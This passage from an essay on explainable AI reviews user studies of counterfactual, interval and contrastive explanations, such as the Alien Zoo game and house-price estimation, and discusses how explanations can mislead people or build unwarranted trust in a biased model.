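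Counterfactuals seem to help most when people can use them directly in the task. Ulrike Kuhl and colleagues designed a game called Alien Zoo, in which players choose plants to feed a group of aliens, and the group grows or shrinks depending on the choice. In one version, players received counterfactual feedback about better outcomes, worse outcomes or both, and a control group received none. Performance was the number of aliens players produced in each round, according to AIhub's interview with Kuhl, *Counterfactuals in explainable AI* (2023). Among the 161 players, those who learned what would have produced a better result did best. Players who saw a mixture also did better than those who saw only worse outcomes or no explanation.

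Another Alien Zoo experiment compared the closest counterfactuals with ones restricted to be plausible given the data. Players learned more from the closest ones, although both groups reported similar experiences of the game. This suggests that requiring a counterfactual to resemble past cases can make it harder to learn from. A plausible counterfactual may still be safer advice for a real loan applicant.

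Counterfactuals improved performance in the Alien Zoo game but not in the insulin task, probably because a player can try the better combination of plants in the next round. In the insulin task, a participant can learn from the threshold what the adviser would have said in another situation, but not whether its advice is right in this one. An applicant who wants to know what to change before applying again is more like the player, but may have to wait years to reapply.

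### Intervals and single points

Röber and colleagues compared point counterfactuals, which give one altered input, such as an income of 901, with interval counterfactuals, which give a range of values that would change the outcome. A decision-tree path already gives intervals, so the comparison is relevant to choosing whether to show people the path's rule or a single altered applicant.

The 236 participants estimated house prices with the help of an AI model. Each group saw either no explanation, feature importance scores, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. In the first part, participants saw the model's prediction and estimated the true price themselves. The group that saw interval counterfactuals had smaller errors than the group that saw no explanation. The other two groups also had somewhat smaller errors, but not significantly so.

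The abstract's claim that intervals are clearly superior to the other explanations is stronger than the results support. On the scale used in the analysis, intervals reduced errors by 0.164, points by 0.123 and importance scores by 0.097. The reduction for intervals is significantly different from zero and the reduction for points is just short of significance (p = 0.079), but the two differ by only 0.041. Röber and colleagues report no significant difference between the types of explanation. Their results support showing intervals rather than no explanation, but give only a slight reason to prefer intervals to points.

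In the second part, participants saw new houses without the model's predictions and had to estimate both the true price and what the model would predict. No group did significantly better than another at either task. In the insulin study, people who had seen explanations were also no better at predicting the system's advice for new cases. In both studies, people used the explanations for the case in front of them but learned little that they could apply to later ones. Warren and colleagues did find an improvement in prediction, perhaps because their system was easier to learn than a model of house prices.

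In the last part, participants chose whether to use the model's estimate or their own. The group that had seen intervals chose the model more often than the group without explanations, which Röber and colleagues interpret as greater trust. Using the model was usually sensible, because people tended to make larger errors on their own. When three of the ten features were hidden, this difference disappeared and all groups chose the model more than half the time. The results do not show whether intervals helped people recognise the houses the model got wrong.

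### Addressing what people expected

In a 2021 experiment, Maria Riveiro and Serge Thill tested whether contrastive explanations are most useful when an output is surprising, as they should be given that they are meant to answer "why this rather than what I expected?" They showed 181 people the outputs of a program that classified texts. Explanations of why the program chose its output suited people who had expected that output, but when people had expected something else, neither these explanations nor counterfactuals seemed adequate.

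Maruf and colleagues had more success in their other study, which used trees to predict nursery admissions and whether customers would leave a phone company. Their explanations begin with what someone might reasonably expect, then give the reason the prediction differs. In one example, the tree gives priority to a child who already has good childcare. The explanation first states that 54 percent of such children go on the waiting list and 11 percent get priority. It then adds that priority is almost certain if the parents also have challenging jobs and the child's health is average.

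People generally rated these explanations at least as highly as a plain description of the path, and valued them most when they had expected a different outcome. The two results may differ because Maruf and colleagues' explanations address the reason for the surprise, while a bare counterfactual only describes what would have produced the expected output. However, Maruf and colleagues inferred the expectations from the data instead of asking participants beforehand, so a program that used this approach could still be wrong about what a particular person expects.

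In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2025), Buçinca and colleagues test a system that predicts what a person would probably choose and explains how its own choice differs. In an experiment with 628 people, those who saw these explanations became better at making decisions by themselves than those who saw explanations of the system's choice alone. Their decisions with the system's help were no less accurate.

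This is the strongest evidence here for choosing the foil to suit the person. It doesn't show that the nearest foil in a decision tree has the same benefit, because the nearest leaf may not match what anyone expected.

### Reading too much into one answer

Sokol and Flach warned that people overgeneralise counterfactuals, for example by applying the young clerk's threshold of 900 to a clerk of 30. Measuring this requires a system in which one feature's threshold depends on the value of another, and test cases where the threshold people were shown no longer applies.

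The insulin experiments could not have detected people wrongly applying a threshold from one situation to another, because their thresholds were the same in every situation. For example, a participant who assumed that the 17-minute exercise limit applied on both hot and cold days was right. Participants instead reported difficulty applying what they had learned to new situations. The house-price experiment is a better test in principle, since the effect of one feature may depend on the others. But Röber and colleagues report average errors, which could hide cases where the explanations misled people about some houses and helped them with others.

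One promising remedy is to let people try other inputs. Maruf and colleagues describe an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which participants could change feature values and see how a model's prediction changed. Compared with a fixed display, this improved both their measured understanding of the model and how well they felt they understood it. The model was a linear regressor, but the same approach would quickly show people using the loan tree that a clerk's income threshold rises after the age of 25.

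People also sometimes mistake a counterfactual about a model for a fact about the world. Marko Tešić and Ulrike Hahn found in two experiments, published in 2022 with 364 participants in total, that people who had seen counterfactual explanations of an AI system's predictions were more likely to believe that the features mentioned were real-world causes. In the lender's case, someone might conclude that a higher income makes clerks more likely to repay.

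In the second experiment, Tešić and Hahn warned people that AI systems pick up correlations that need not be causal, and this reduced the effect. A lender could easily add such a warning to its explanations.

### Trusting the wrong system

An explanation can also make people trust a model that they would reject if they knew how it worked. Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani demonstrated this in *"How do I fool you?"* (2020) with a bail-decision model that relied on race and gender. They produced rules that matched most of the model's outputs but replaced race and gender with correlated features. People who knew about bail decisions were much more likely to trust the model after seeing these rules than after seeing rules that included race and gender.

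Lakkaraju and Bastani did not use counterfactuals, but their rules were high-fidelity surrogates, like the trees that produce counterfactuals. Participants could not have discovered the deception from the rules alone, because nothing in them was implausible. Readers have less reason to doubt a misleading explanation when its features look sensible.

Knowing the subject gives people some protection against wrong decisions, though the evidence is mixed. When Celar and Byrne's system made correct decisions, people found its explanations more helpful and made more accurate judgements about drinking and driving than about chemicals. When its decisions were wrong, both results reversed. People may have found the explanations about drinking and driving less helpful because they noticed a conflict with what they already knew. But in an experiment by Wang and Yin, which Stepin and colleagues mention,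 counterfactuals improved understanding among people with enough knowledge of the subject but did not make their trust depend more closely on whether the model was right.

None of these experiments varied the counterfactual validity of a surrogate and measured whether people noticed. In the second insulin experiment, the advice was sometimes wrong, but the explanations correctly described the faulty system that gave it. With a surrogate, the network's decision may be reasonable while the explanation is false. People who learn to spot bad advice won't necessarily spot a false explanation.

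A simple test could use the network that grants loans only to people with a salary account. One group of participants would read that a salary account is enough, which is true. A second would read that a savings account is enough, which is false, and a third would read that both are needed, although the savings account is unnecessary. Everyone would then rate the explanation and predict the network's output for other customers. If the groups gave similar ratings, people would have failed to notice the errors. Half of each group could also run the suggested change through the network, which would show whether one check is enough to correct their mistakes. The check should expose the second group's explanation as false, but the third group would see the loan granted and could still believe that the savings account mattered.
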